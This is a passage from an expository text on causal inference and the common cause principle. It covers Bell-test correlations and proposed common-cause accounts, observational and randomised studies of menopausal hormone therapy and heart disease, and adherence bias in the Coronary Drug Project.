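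This keeps much of Reichenbach's picture but changes what an investigator can learn from a common cause. A physicist who knows everything quantum theory says about a pair can still predict one result better after seeing the other, whereas a stage manager who knows that the food was tainted cannot predict one actor's illness any better after learning of another's.

Gábor Hofer-Szabó and Péter Vecsernyés kept an equation that looks like screening off but dropped the law of total probability. Their common cause is a possible measurement on the pair whose outcome would screen off the two results from each other. Since this measurement would disturb the pair, the correlation without it need not be an average of the correlations with it. Cavalcanti and Lal show that this definition is far too easy to satisfy, because any complete set of unentangled states for the two particles counts as a common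 cause of any quantum correlation. Naming such a set therefore explains nothing about a particular correlation. They also doubt whether a measurement that nobody made could cause events that happened.

According to Price, Harvey Brown and Christopher Timpson argued in 2016 that Reichenbach left out a kind of explanation. If a pair has a property that does not reduce to properties of its two members, this shared property can explain the correlation directly. Nothing has to travel between the stations, because the property arose from an earlier state of the whole pair under laws that act locally. The drawback is that the state of the world is then more than the sum of what is true in each place.

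Brown and Timpson find this kind of explanation in Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which all possible results of a measurement occur, each in its own branch of the world. Bell's argument assumes that each measurement has a single result, so it does not apply to this interpretation. A reader who cannot accept the branches might still accept non-separable states, but would need another account of how each station gets a single result.

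Even in quantum theory, a strong enough correlation can require a common cause. *Coordination Requires a Common Cause in Quantum Theory* (2026) considers the four-particle GHZ state, in which four particles can all give the same random result. The paper proves that no network can produce this state unless all four parties share a quantum common cause, even if they share unlimited ordinary information. This result supports keeping the common cause and giving up ordinary screening off.

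### Fine-tuning

In 2015 Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens gave a reason to change the idea of a cause rather than add hidden influences. They asked which causal graphs a search program would draw from the records of a Bell test. In those records, the two settings are independent, and each station's results do not depend on the other's setting. Faithfulness is the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph requires it. It rules out any arrow from one station's setting to the other station's result, and any link between the settings. A graph that fits these independences without an exact cancellation has a common cause of the results and an arrow from each setting to the result at its own station. That graph implies S ≤ 2, but S is greater than 2 in the records.

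Wood and Spekkens proved that every classical causal model of the records must therefore violate faithfulness, because it needs an extra influence that is exactly hidden in the observed statistics. Suppose the first station's result is a fair coin toss, and an influence faster than light makes the second result fit the pattern in 85% of runs. The second result is still +1 half the time, however the switches are set. But if the coin came up +1 with probability 0.6, then with the second switch at 1, the second result would be +1 in 57% of runs when the first switch was at 0 and in 43% when it was at 1. Any bias in the coin would therefore let someone at the first station send messages faster than light, given enough pairs prepared in advance.

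Superdeterministic and retrocausal models need a similar balance. *Bell's go theorem* (Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa, 2026) therefore calls all classical causal explanations of the records conspiratorial.

This is a strong objection, but it doesn't prove that the influences are absent. A thermostat is designed to remove the correlation between furnace and room temperature, even though the furnace heats the room. Believers in Bohmian mechanics similarly argue that the fair coin corresponds to a kind of equilibrium, which a system would reach much as hot and cold water reach the same temperature. Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, notes that access to systems outside this equilibrium would make signalling possible. If anyone found such a system, the hidden influence would be detectable.

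### Price's selection account

Price argues that the correlations in a Bell test are selection effects, like the correlation in Berkson's hospital. If he is right, quantum theory requires no new exception to the common cause principle, which already has one for selection effects.

The four standard entangled states, called the Bell states, all give correlations as strong as those above, but the pattern of agreement differs. For directions θ and φ, the average products are cos(θ − φ), cos(θ + φ) and the negatives of these two. If a machine picks one of the four states at random for each run, the averages cancel and the two stations' results are uncorrelated. Sorting the runs by state brings the correlations back. An ordinary Bell test uses only one state, so Price treats preparing it as a selection, made in advance, from a larger uncorrelated group in which most of the runs never take place.

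The cancellation requires the four states to be equally common in the larger group, and Price has to justify this because experimenters can choose any proportions. He offers to postulate it, but also supports it with a different kind of Bell test that uses entanglement swapping. Two sources each produce a pair of particles. One particle from each pair goes to a device in the middle, which gives one of four results, and the other two particles go to the stations. According to quantum theory, the four results are equally likely. The stations' results are uncorrelated over all runs, but correlated among runs with the same middle result.

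If the middle measurement comes last, its result depends on what happened at both stations, at least in the standard account of measurement. The result is then a collider, and sorting by it produces ordinary selection bias. *Entanglement Swapping and Action at a Distance* (2021) made this point about a version of the Delft experiment with a late middle measurement. Price adds that the statistics are the same if the middle measurement comes first, or if an experimenter prepares the state in an ordinary test. Physicists widely believe that the basic laws do not distinguish past from future, and he infers that the four initial states would be equally likely too if nobody controlled them.

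Selecting in advance also explains why these correlations seem more than accidental. Price and Wharton imagine a college that admits students who are clever or athletic, so the two traits are negatively correlated among its students. If Holly, who is clever but clumsy, had been less clever, she would have been no more athletic and would not have been admitted. But if fate had guaranteed her a place, being less clever would have meant being more athletic. An experimenter who fixes the initial state provides a similar guarantee, so a different result at one station would have required a different result at the other.

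Another of Price's examples leads to what seems to be the strongest objection. Alice and Bob each choose a setting and toss a coin for the result, and Charlie then decides which runs to keep. If he keeps 85% of the runs that fit the pattern and 15% of those that do not, the kept runs give an S of about 2.83 without any quantum physics. This works because Charlie sees the settings and results before he decides. If he had to sort the runs before Alice and Bob chose their settings, his labels would be part of λ, and by the proof above no group could have an S above 2. In an ordinary Bell test, the experimenter prepares the state before the stations choose their settings.

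Wharton and Price (2025), in *Bell Inequality Violations Without Entanglement?*, use this kind of reasoning against an experiment that seemed to violate a Bell inequality without entanglement. They build a classical analogue that gives essentially the same results and attribute both violations to discarding runs afterwards. Unlike a selection made before the settings exist, discarding runs afterwards can break setting independence.

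Ordinary selection therefore cannot produce the result of an ordinary Bell test. That result requires the peculiar quantum relation between the prepared state and the later results, which Price says he takes for granted. He also acknowledges that in a classical version of his model, control by Alice and Bob would destroy the correlations, whereas in Bell tests they control their settings and the correlations survive. Price has found a consistent way to classify the correlations as selection effects, but this does not explain how the particles come to match, which is the question that troubled Einstein.

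The classification also applies easily, even to the coins from Price's mint, which have an obvious common cause. To rule out a causal explanation in a Bell test, Price relies on Bell's theorem and relativity. *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (Price and Wharton 2023), an earlier version, already claimed to do without influence from the future. But for the initial state to be a true collider, like admission to Berkson's hospital, the measurements must influence it, and Price grants that this would be retrocausal.

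### Two other proposals from 2026

Catani and colleagues redefine the common cause. An ordinary common cause works like a plan that gives an outcome for each of the four possible measurements, although a single run can include only one measurement at each station. They replace it with "records", each of which can link two combinations of settings that share a measurement. For example, a record for the first station's setting 0 covers both of the second station's settings but gives no outcome for the first station's setting 1.

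For any one combination of settings, the weights of the records behave like ordinary probabilities. Across combinations they need not add up in the usual way, which lets S exceed 2 while each result still depends only on the record and the local setting. The framework reproduces the quantum value of 2.83, but it also allows S to reach 4, the highest value that arithmetic permits. Catani and colleagues therefore still need to explain why S does not exceed 2.83 in nature. They also impose the rule against signalling and have not yet derived it. Cavalcanti and Lal's doubt about unmade measurements seems to arise here too, since a record specifies results for a combination of settings that did not occur.

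Beck compares the Bell test with two measurements in a row on one particle. Apart from a sign, the correlation between the two results depends on the angle in the same way as in an entangled pair. He argues that measuring one particle of a pair reveals what the other would have done, so a Bell test indirectly reconstructs the sequence of measurements and needs no influence between the stations. He reports that Bell knew of the single-particle case and thought it irrelevant because local hidden variables can easily explain it. The first measurement can change the particle before the second one, whereas in a Bell test the distant measurement has no time to affect the other particle. Beck leaves open which local hidden variables could reproduce the quantum results.

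### Whether experiment has refuted the principle

Miklós Rédei, who helped prove the theorems about hidden common causes, argues in *Assessing the status of the common cause principle* (2014) that there is no strictly empirical evidence against the principle. Part of his case concerns quantum field theory, which combines quantum theory with relativity and predicts many correlations between distant regions. The theory's probability spaces contain a common cause for every such correlation, but a proper cause should also lie where it could have influenced both regions. Physicists know that the theory contains causes in the larger area from which an influence could have reached at least one of the regions. They do not know whether it also contains causes in the smaller area from which an influence could have reached both.

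The rest of his case is that Bell tests exclude only common causes that satisfy further conditions, such as hidden locality and the strong form of setting independence. These conditions relate unobserved causes to observed events, so nobody can test them without first finding the causes. Experimenters can check that one station's results do not depend on the other's setting, but they cannot check that this would still hold if they knew λ.

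Rédei is right about the logic. But a defender who blames one of the untested conditions for Bell test results should say what the hidden cause is, as Fisher did with his gene, and where else its influence would show. Bohmian mechanics goes some way towards this, since it predicts which systems would allow signalling, but no one has found such a system.

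## Hormone therapy and heart disease: how random assignment settles the question

Nobody could assign smoking at random, so researchers had to use twins and Cornfield's inequality to argue against a hidden common cause. Hormone therapy after menopause is a rare case in which researchers first followed women who had chosen the treatment and later assigned it at random. The two kinds of study gave opposite results for heart disease.

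According to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), more than one in four American women took oestrogen in the 1990s, alone or with progestin, a synthetic version of the hormone progesterone. The treatment relieves hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause, and many women and doctors also expected it to prevent heart disease.

### The Nurses' Health Study

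Much of the evidence for this came from the Nurses' Health Study, which surveyed 121,700 nurses aged 30 to 55 about their health and hormone use in 1976 and every two years afterwards. *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease* reported ten-year results in which women on oestrogen had 0.56 times the usual risk of a heart attack or coronary death. In *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues (1996) found a relative risk of 0.39 for women who took oestrogen with progestin.

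In the fullest analysis, *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000) followed 70,533 women for up to 20 years. Current users of hormones had 98 heart attacks or coronary deaths per 100,000 women a year, against 185 among women who had never used them. The relative risk, adjusted for age, was 0.54. Adjusting for weight, smoking and other known risks raised it to 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71), mainly because the users were leaner and smoked less. Adjusting further for diet, exercise, aspirin and vitamins raised it to 0.64.

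Grodstein and colleagues considered the other explanations that the common cause principle allows. They excluded women with heart disease or cancer, because illness might have changed their use of hormones. They also doubted that a common cause explained the correlation, because all the participants were registered nurses with medical knowledge and access to care. The results were also almost the same among women who saw a doctor regularly or had no known risk factors.

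But a relative risk of 0.61 is much easier to explain away than the one for smoking and lung cancer. The E-value is how strong a hidden common cause would need to be to explain an association fully. It is about 2.7 here, compared with about 17.5 for smoking.

### The Women's Health Initiative

Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, reported a randomised trial from the Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme. Between 1993 and 1998, 40 clinics enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had not had a hysterectomy. A computer program randomly assigned 8,506 of them to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to a placebo that looked the same.

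The researchers had planned to follow the women for about 8.5 years. They stopped the tablets after an average of 5.2 years on the advice of the trial's monitoring board, because breast cancer was more common in the hormone group and the overall harm seemed to outweigh the benefit. By then 164 women in the hormone group and 122 in the placebo group had had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The yearly rates were 37 and 30 per 10,000 women, a hazard ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). Strokes and blood clots in the lungs were also more common with hormones, while hip fractures and bowel cancer were less common.

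The interval of 1.02 to 1.63 would be right for a single test of a single disease, but the board had examined the data ten times and was watching several diseases, which made a striking difference more likely to arise by chance. Rossouw and colleagues therefore also calculated a wider interval, 0.85 to 1.97. It includes 1, so the trial did not firmly establish that the tablets cause heart disease. But even the wider interval excludes 0.61, so the trial is strong evidence against the large benefit that the nurses' records had suggested.

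Women and their doctors reacted quickly. *Instrumental Variable Methods Reveal Larger Effects of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, by Angrist, Kowalski and colleagues, reports that 39% of American women aged 52 to 65 used hormone therapy in 2001 and 8% in 2009.

### Why assignment by chance works

Suppose heart disease is correlated with the treatment in such a trial. The disease did not cause the treatment, because the disease came later. The two have no common cause, because the treatment was assigned only by a chance device, and nothing that affects a woman's heart also affects the device. By the common cause principle, the treatment therefore caused the disease.

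This argument works only if the correlation is real, and a trial shows only an association in its sample, so the confidence interval matters. Selection could also create a correlation, as it did in Berkson's hospital. To prevent this, Rossouw and colleagues compared everyone in the hormone group with everyone in the placebo group, including women who had stopped taking their tablets. They lost touch with only 3.5% of the participants.

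Causal graphs make the same point. Let "prospects" stand for everything about a woman that affects her chance of heart disease apart from hormones. When women choose for themselves, the graph may contain these arrows:

- prospects → hormones
- prospects → heart disease
- hormones → heart disease

When a chance device decides, the graph becomes

chance device → hormones → heart disease ← prospects

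Random assignment removes the arrow from prospects to hormones. Nielsen's *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?* uses the example of smoking to describe how random assignment breaks the link between the treatment and any hidden factor. The only remaining path between hormones and prospects runs through heart disease, which is a collider on that path, so hormones and prospects are independent. Any correlation between hormones and heart disease must therefore come from the arrow that joins them.

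Write H for a woman's prospects, T for the treatment and D for heart disease. If women choose, the probability of any combination is

p(H) × p(T | H) × p(D | T & H)

and if chance decides, it is

p(H) × p(T) × p(D | T & H)

Random assignment changes how women come to take hormones, but not how hormones affect the heart. Cartwright denies that one part of a system can always be changed without changing the rest, but it is hard to see how a computer's choice of tablet could alter what the tablet does. In *Causal Inference in Biomedical Research*, Baetu makes the related argument that, in experiments generally, changing the treatment would not change the disease if the treatment were merely an effect of the disease or if both were effects of something else.

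Fisher introduced random assignment in the 1920s for field trials at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Soil varies across a field, and an experimenter who picks the plots for a new fertiliser may favour the better ones without noticing, so Fisher assigned the plots at random. Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's partner in the smoking research, brought the method into mainstream medicine with a British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948.

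### Potential outcomes and the selection term

Statisticians often explain random assignment with potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman used the idea for field experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in the 1970s. Each woman has two potential outcomes. Y₁ is 1 if she would develop heart disease with hormones and 0 if she would not, and Y₀ is defined the same way for the case where she does not take hormones. The effect of hormones on her is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe this difference, because she either takes hormones or does not.

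An observational study compares the average of Y₁ among women who take hormones with the average of Y₀ among women who don't. Write E[Y₀ | takers] for the average of Y₀ among the takers, which is the proportion of them who would have developed heart disease without hormones. Adding and subtracting this number gives

observed difference = effect on the takers + selection term

where

observed difference = E[Y₁ | takers] − E[Y₀ | non-takers]

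effect on the takers = E[Y₁ | takers] − E[Y₀ | takers]

selection term = E[Y₀ | takers] − E[Y₀ | non-takers]

The selection term is the difference in heart disease that would exist between the two groups if nobody took hormones. It is called that because it depends on how women end up in each group, so a common cause such as wealth contributes to it.

A chance device is independent of a woman's prospects, including Y₀ and Y₁. If the device decides who takes hormones, the average of Y₀ is therefore the same in both groups, apart from chance differences, and the selection term is zero on average. The average of Y₁ is also the same in both groups, apart from chance differences, so the effect on the women in the hormone group is, on average, the effect on everyone in the trial.

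For example, suppose half the women in a population are at low risk of heart disease and half at high risk, and a drug adds one percentage point to everyone's risk.

| | Low-risk women | High-risk women |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the drug | 2% | 6% |
| Risk with the drug | 3% | 7% |
| Proportion who choose the drug | 80% | 20% |

Four in five takers are low-risk, so the takers' rate of heart disease is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 7% = 3.8%. Four in five non-takers are high-risk, so their rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%. The drug seems to lower the risk by 1.4 points. Without the drug, however, the takers' rate would have been 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%, so the drug raises their risk by 3.8 − 2.8 = 1 point. The selection term is 2.8 − 5.2 = −2.4 points, and adding it to the effect on the takers gives the observed difference of −1.4 points.

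If chance decides who takes the drug, half of each group is low-risk. The rates are then 5% with the drug and 4% without it, and the difference is the true effect of 1 point. With 8,000 women in each group, chance imbalance would typically change this difference by only about 0.03 points.

A researcher who knew which women were high-risk would not need a trial. She could compare takers with non-takers at the same level of risk and find heart disease in 3% against 2% of low-risk women and 7% against 6% of high-risk women. If she had only a questionnaire that classified each woman correctly 80% of the time, she would find rates of 3.2% for takers and 4.0% for non-takers among women classified as low-risk, and 5.0% and 5.8% among those classified as high-risk. The drug would still seem to protect, by 0.8 percentage points instead of 1.4. Adjustment would have moved the result towards the truth,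 but she could not tell from the adjusted figures how much further it should go. The ratios for the nurses' hormone use also moved towards less apparent protection as adjustments accumulated, from 0.54 to 0.61 to 0.64.

### What random assignment takes for granted

With random assignment, researchers don't have to identify or measure the common causes of treatment and outcome. But they have to assume that the chance device is independent of the patients' prospects, and they can check this only for characteristics they have measured. In the Women's Health Initiative trial, 10.5% of each group smoked, and the average body mass index was 28.5 in both. Of the 26 characteristics that Rossouw and colleagues tested, one differed significantly between the groups at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce.

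For unmeasured factors, the assumption rests on the common cause principle. If correlated things always have a causal link, then things without one are not correlated. A computer's random numbers and the state of a woman's arteries have no causal link, since neither affects the other and nothing affects both, so they are independent. Setting independence in a Bell test rests on the same reasoning. Someone who rejected the principle for everyday objects would need another reason to trust a randomised trial.

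Because the principle has exceptions, an assignment method with no causal link to the patients can still produce groups that differ in health. Suppose a clinic gave hormones to everyone who enrolled in the first two years and the placebo to everyone who enrolled later. The calendar does not affect anyone's arteries, but if the health of new participants gradually changed, the two groups would differ, much as sea levels and bread prices are associated because both rise over time. The Women's Health Initiative shuffled the assignments within blocks of participants, separately for each clinic and age group, so that neither treatment could be concentrated in one period.

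People can also interfere with random assignment. A doctor who knew the next assignment might steer a frail patient away from it. *Arguments for Randomizing* (Suppes 1983) treats randomization as a powerful safeguard for causal inference, though not a guarantee. An experimenter who picks the groups by hand can favour one of them without knowing it, but breaking an announced random scheme takes a deliberate act. Suppes compares the unconscious bias to a venial sin and the deliberate violation to a mortal one.

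Suppes also notes that someone who looks at the data after an experiment can always construct an event that makes a cause look spurious, unless the cause makes its effect certain. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues' method of marking some of the cases does this even with data from a randomized trial. But in a trial the mark could not represent a common cause, because a common cause would have had to influence which treatment the computer assigned.

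Random assignment removes the arrows into the treatment, but the assignment may still affect the outcome other than through the drug. For example, if women who knew they were taking hormones saw their doctors more often, more of their heart attacks might be recorded. A placebo prevents this only if nobody can tell the tablets apart. Clinic gynaecologists learned which tablets 3,444 women in the hormone group and 548 in the placebo group were taking, mainly to manage bleeding, which hormones can cause. This probably had little effect on the result, because the gynaecologists had no part in recording outcomes and the doctors who confirmed the heart attacks did not know the assignments.

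The trial measured the effect of being assigned to hormones, which is smaller than the effect of taking them because many women did not keep to their assignment. Angrist and colleagues estimate that the harms and benefits of taking hormones for at least a year are both 22% larger than those of assignment.

### Why the nurses' records misled

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that healthier or better-off women were more likely to take hormones. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* cites one study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status brought the observational results close to those of the trials. But when researchers reanalyzed the nurses' records, they found that much of the conflict came from how the original analysis had counted time.

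Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, treated the records as a series of imaginary trials. In each one they divided the eligible women into those who had just started oestrogen with progestin and those who had not, and followed both groups whatever the women did later. Several of the original investigators, including Grodstein and Manson, took part. For the first two years after starting, the hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 (interval 0.92 to 2.20). The yearly counts that Rossouw and colleagues published also give a ratio of about 1.4 for the trial's first two years. Over the nurses' whole follow-up, the ratio was 0.96 (interval 0.78 to 1.18), so the large benefit no longer appeared.

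The original analysis compared women already taking hormones with women who had never taken them. Grodstein and colleagues assigned each nurse to a group according to her answers at the start of each two-year period. If a nurse started hormones for the first time between two questionnaires and had a heart attack before the second, the analysis counted her heart attack in the group that had never used them. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that this limited what they could learn about the first months of use.

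An example with exaggerated numbers shows how much such a gap can matter. Suppose 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 do not, and that 100 in each group have arteries that put them at risk of a heart attack. Normally a tenth of the women at risk have a heart attack each year. Suppose hormones raise this to a half in the first year and have no effect afterwards. In the first year there are 50 heart attacks among the users and 10 among the others. That leaves 50 women at risk among the 950 remaining users and 90 among the 990 others, so in the second year there are 5 heart attacks among the users and 9 among the others. A researcher who starts counting in the second year misses the women whom the hormones harmed in the first, and so finds a 42% lower rate among the users, although hormones caused 36 extra heart attacks over the two years.

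The Women's Health Initiative also ran an observational study, which recruited women from the same areas and clinics as the trial. Prentice, Langer and colleagues compared the two in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*. When they adjusted only for age, the observational study's hazard ratios were 39% to 48% lower than the trial's. But the ratios fell with time since starting hormones, and the observational study had more long-term users. Once they accounted for this and other differences between the women, the two studies roughly agreed on heart disease. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* uses the hormone studies as an example of why researchers should follow people from when they start a drug.

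Both reanalyses reproduced the trial's result fairly well with ordinary adjustments, so a hidden common cause was probably not the main problem. One may still have contributed, since the intervals are wide and the nurses' overall ratio of 0.96 is still below the trial's. Hernán and colleagues also already knew the trial's result. Their method makes sense on its own, but the trial exposed the fault in the old one. Papineau notes that epidemiologists tend to believe a good choice of variables can often deal with hidden common causes, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. Here a good choice of variables was not enough, because the analysis also had to begin at the right moment.

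### Women near menopause

The nurses and the trial participants also took hormones at different times of life. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy* reports that participants in the Women's Health Initiative trials were 63 on average, and most were more than ten years past menopause. Many women outside the trials start hormones around menopause, when they have symptoms. A trial measures the average effect on its participants, and the effect on other women may differ. According to the "timing hypothesis", hormones are safer for the heart, or even protect it, if women start them early.

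*Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2007) tested this by combining the trial of oestrogen plus progestin with a second trial, of oestrogen alone, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. The table compares its hazard ratios for coronary heart disease with those from the nurses' records.

| Time since menopause | Randomised trials | Nurses' records, as Hernán and colleagues analysed them |
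|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) |
| 10 to 19 years | 1.10 (0.84 to 1.45) | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) for 10 years or more |
| 20 years or more | 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) | |

The two columns agree well, although the nurses' figures cover only oestrogen with progestin. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and in length of follow-up could largely explain the conflict between the studies.

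This does not prove that hormones protect younger women. In the trials, the probability of so strong a trend arising by chance was 0.02, which did not meet the threshold used in the 2007 analysis. Each ratio is a fair comparison because women within each row of the table were randomly assigned to take hormones or not. But time since menopause was not randomly assigned, so a difference between the rows might come from something else that changes with age. NEJM Clinician advised doctors that research had not identified any period after menopause when hormone therapy is known with confidence to be free of risk. In the combined trials, the risk of stroke was higher with hormones (a ratio of 1.32) and did not vary significantly with time since menopause.

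Few women close to menopause have heart attacks, so the evidence about them is limited. In the trial of oestrogen with progestin, I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) reports 31 cases of heart disease among the 2,782 women within ten years of menopause who took hormones, and 34 among the 2,712 who took a placebo. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.76 at the usual 5% level, a trial would need about 400 cases. At the same rate of heart disease, it would have to follow some 35,000 such women for as long as the original trial did.

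### The warnings and their removal

After 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a black box warning, its most prominent kind, on the labels of all oestrogen products. In November 2025 it announced that it would remove the boxed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. The boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining stays on products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body. The FDA approved the first new labels on 12 February 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA approves labeling changes for six menopausal hormone therapy products*). The risks of heart disease and breast cancer still appear in a less prominent section of the label (Skyscape, 2026, *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms*).

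To support the change, the FDA stated that randomised studies show lower mortality and fewer fractures in women who start hormones within ten years of menopause. The Women's Health Initiative only partly supports the claim about mortality. In the 2007 analysis, the hazard ratio for death was 0.70 for women in their fifties and 1.14 for women in their seventies, but the trend across age groups was not statistically significant. *Menopausal hormone therapy and long-term all-cause and cause-specific mortality* reports that over 18 years, 27.1% of the women in the hormone groups died, compared with 27.6% in the placebo groups. Those figures cover all ages, so they can't show whether the younger women benefited.

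Manson, who worked on both the nurses' study and the Women's Health Initiative, thought the boxed warning scared people away. According to OPB, she told reporters that without it there might be more attention to how the findings differ by age and health. In a 2024 review that Angrist and colleagues quote, Women's Health Initiative researchers considered hormones appropriate for women in early menopause who have troublesome hot flashes and no medical reason to avoid them, but recommended against taking hormones to prevent chronic disease. The FDA lists moderate to severe hot flashes, vaginal dryness and the prevention of bone loss as approved uses, but not the prevention of heart disease.

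## The Coronary Drug Project: what random assignment leaves open

Random assignment protects a comparison from common causes only if researchers compare the groups that chance formed. The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs, is the standard example of what happens when they compare other groups instead. Between 1966 and 1969 its investigators enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned each to one of five drugs or a placebo. One drug, clofibrate, changes the level of fats in the blood. Within five years, 20.0% of the 1,103 men assigned to clofibrate had died, against 20.9% of the 2,789 assigned to the placebo. Chance could easily have produced a difference this small.

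### The men who took their capsules

About a third of the men in each group took less than 80% of their prescribed capsules, so clofibrate might still have helped the men who actually took it. In 1980 the investigators published death rates according to how much the men had taken. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the figures:

| Died within five years | Took at least 80% of capsules | Took less than 80% |
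|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The gap in mortality between men who took their capsules regularly and men who didn't was wider in the placebo group than in the clofibrate group. The clofibrate row alone therefore doesn't show that taking the drug cuts the risk of death by more than a third.

The common cause principle allows three explanations of the placebo gap. The capsules may have kept men alive, approaching death may have stopped men taking them, or something else, such as a man's health or habits, may have affected both. The capsules are an unlikely cause, since a placebo is less likely to prevent death than to relieve, say, pain. Approaching death accounts for some of the gap. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, found that men who had missed their previous visit died at 1.8 times the rate of men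 who had attended it. The 1980 analysis counted a missed visit as no capsules taken. Murray and Hernán also found that smokers and men with heart failure or angina were more likely to fall behind with their capsules, which makes smoking and these conditions likely common causes.

Random assignment determined what was in a man's capsules but not whether he swallowed them. Grouping the men by what they took therefore lets their prospects affect which group they are in, which random assignment had prevented. If a placebo has no effect on death, the whole gap of 13.1 percentage points is the selection term, the difference that would exist if nobody had the treatment. Researchers can rarely observe this term directly.

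The men who took their capsules died at almost the same rate in both groups, which fits the trial's main result. But random assignment does not protect this comparison either. Men may give up a drug because of its side effects and a placebo because it does not seem to help, so those who persist with one may differ from those who persist with the other. Read the same way, the right-hand column would mean that clofibrate helped only the men who skipped many of their capsules.

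Other trials have found the same pattern. In a trial of aspirin after a heart attack, 6.1% of the men and women who reliably took their aspirin died, compared with 21.9% of those who did not. In the placebo group, the figures were 5.1% and 22.0%. The James Lind Library also cites a 2006 analysis of many trials. In that analysis, patients who reliably took a placebo had 0.56 times the odds of death of those who did not, and for beneficial drugs the ratio was 0.55. For harmful drugs it was 2.9, so a strong enough real effect can outweigh the selection term.

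### How far measured factors closed the gap

The 1980 investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, but the placebo gap fell only to 9.4 points. According to Murray and Hernán, lecturers still cite this result as a warning against comparing patients by what they took. The official data tapes were corrupted in the 1990s, but Paul Canner, the trial's chief statistician, had kept a copy, so Murray and Hernán could reanalyse the placebo group.

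They made two main changes. When a man missed a visit, they assumed he was still taking his capsules as he had at his last visit, and they dropped him from the analysis after three missed visits in a row. They also used inverse probability weighting to adjust for what happened to the men after the trial began. Suppose 100 men develop heart failure and only 20 of them keep taking their capsules. Each of the 20 then counts five times, so that they stand for all 100. After weighting, heart failure is no more common among men who stopped than among men who continued, so it can no longer explain a difference in their death rates.

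| Analysis of the placebo group | Gap in five-year deaths |
|---|---|
| The 1980 method, repeated without adjustment | 14.3 points |
| New rule for missed visits | 11.0 points |
| Also adjusted for 39 characteristics at the start | 7.0 points |
| Also adjusted for events during the trial | 2.5 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from −2.1 to 7.0, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. But the result depends heavily on the rule for missed visits. With the 1980 rule and every adjustment, a gap of 7.6 points remains, with an interval of 2.0 to 13.1. The newer rule is better, because a dying man who misses a visit has not necessarily stopped taking his capsules. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), the same two researchers took account of when each man died. Their main analyses gave estimates from −0.7 to 4.5 points, but with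 intervals at least 16 points wide.

This is good evidence that the investigators had measured most of the common causes. But Murray and Hernán knew that the true effect of a placebo was close to zero. Researchers who adjust the results for a real drug don't know its true effect in advance, so they could not tell a remaining gap of 2.5 points from an effect of the drug.

### Analysis by assigned group

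The usual way to avoid the problem is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, regardless of what they took. Joseph Bell used it in a 1941 trial of a whooping cough vaccine, in which some parents refused the vaccine and others obtained it elsewhere. He saw no way to exclude these children "without destroying the randomness of the selection".

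As in the hormone trial, the result is the effect of being assigned to the treatment, which is normally smaller than the effect of taking it. Murray and Hernán point out that this is a particular problem in trials that look for harm, because a dangerous drug can seem safe if enough patients stop taking it.

Assignment can also be used to estimate the effect on those who comply, meaning the patients who take the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise. Some other patients would take it whatever their assignment, and some would never take it. Suppose that assignment affects the outcome only by changing who takes the treatment, and that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned. Then the outcomes of everyone except the compliers are the same, on average, in both groups, so

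difference between assigned groups = share of compliers × effect on compliers

The share of compliers is the proportion who take the treatment in one group minus the proportion in the other. Dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by this share gives the effect on compliers. Statisticians call this method instrumental variable estimation. *Instrumental Variable Methods Reveal Larger Effects of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, by Angrist and colleagues, used it to estimate that taking hormones has effects 22% larger than being assigned to them.

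For clofibrate, *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that 33.5% of the men assigned to the drug took less than 80% of it. If we treat the other 66.5% as the compliers, the effect on them is −0.9/0.665, or about −1.4 points, which is a seventh of the gap between clofibrate takers and non-takers. Dividing also widens the margin of error, so the estimate is no stronger evidence than the original 0.9. The calculation assumes that the drug had no effect on a man who took 70% of his capsules, which is hard to believe. Murray and Hernán therefore consider the method better suited to a single event, such as a bowel examination, than to a drug taken for years.

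### Draft lotteries and inherited genes

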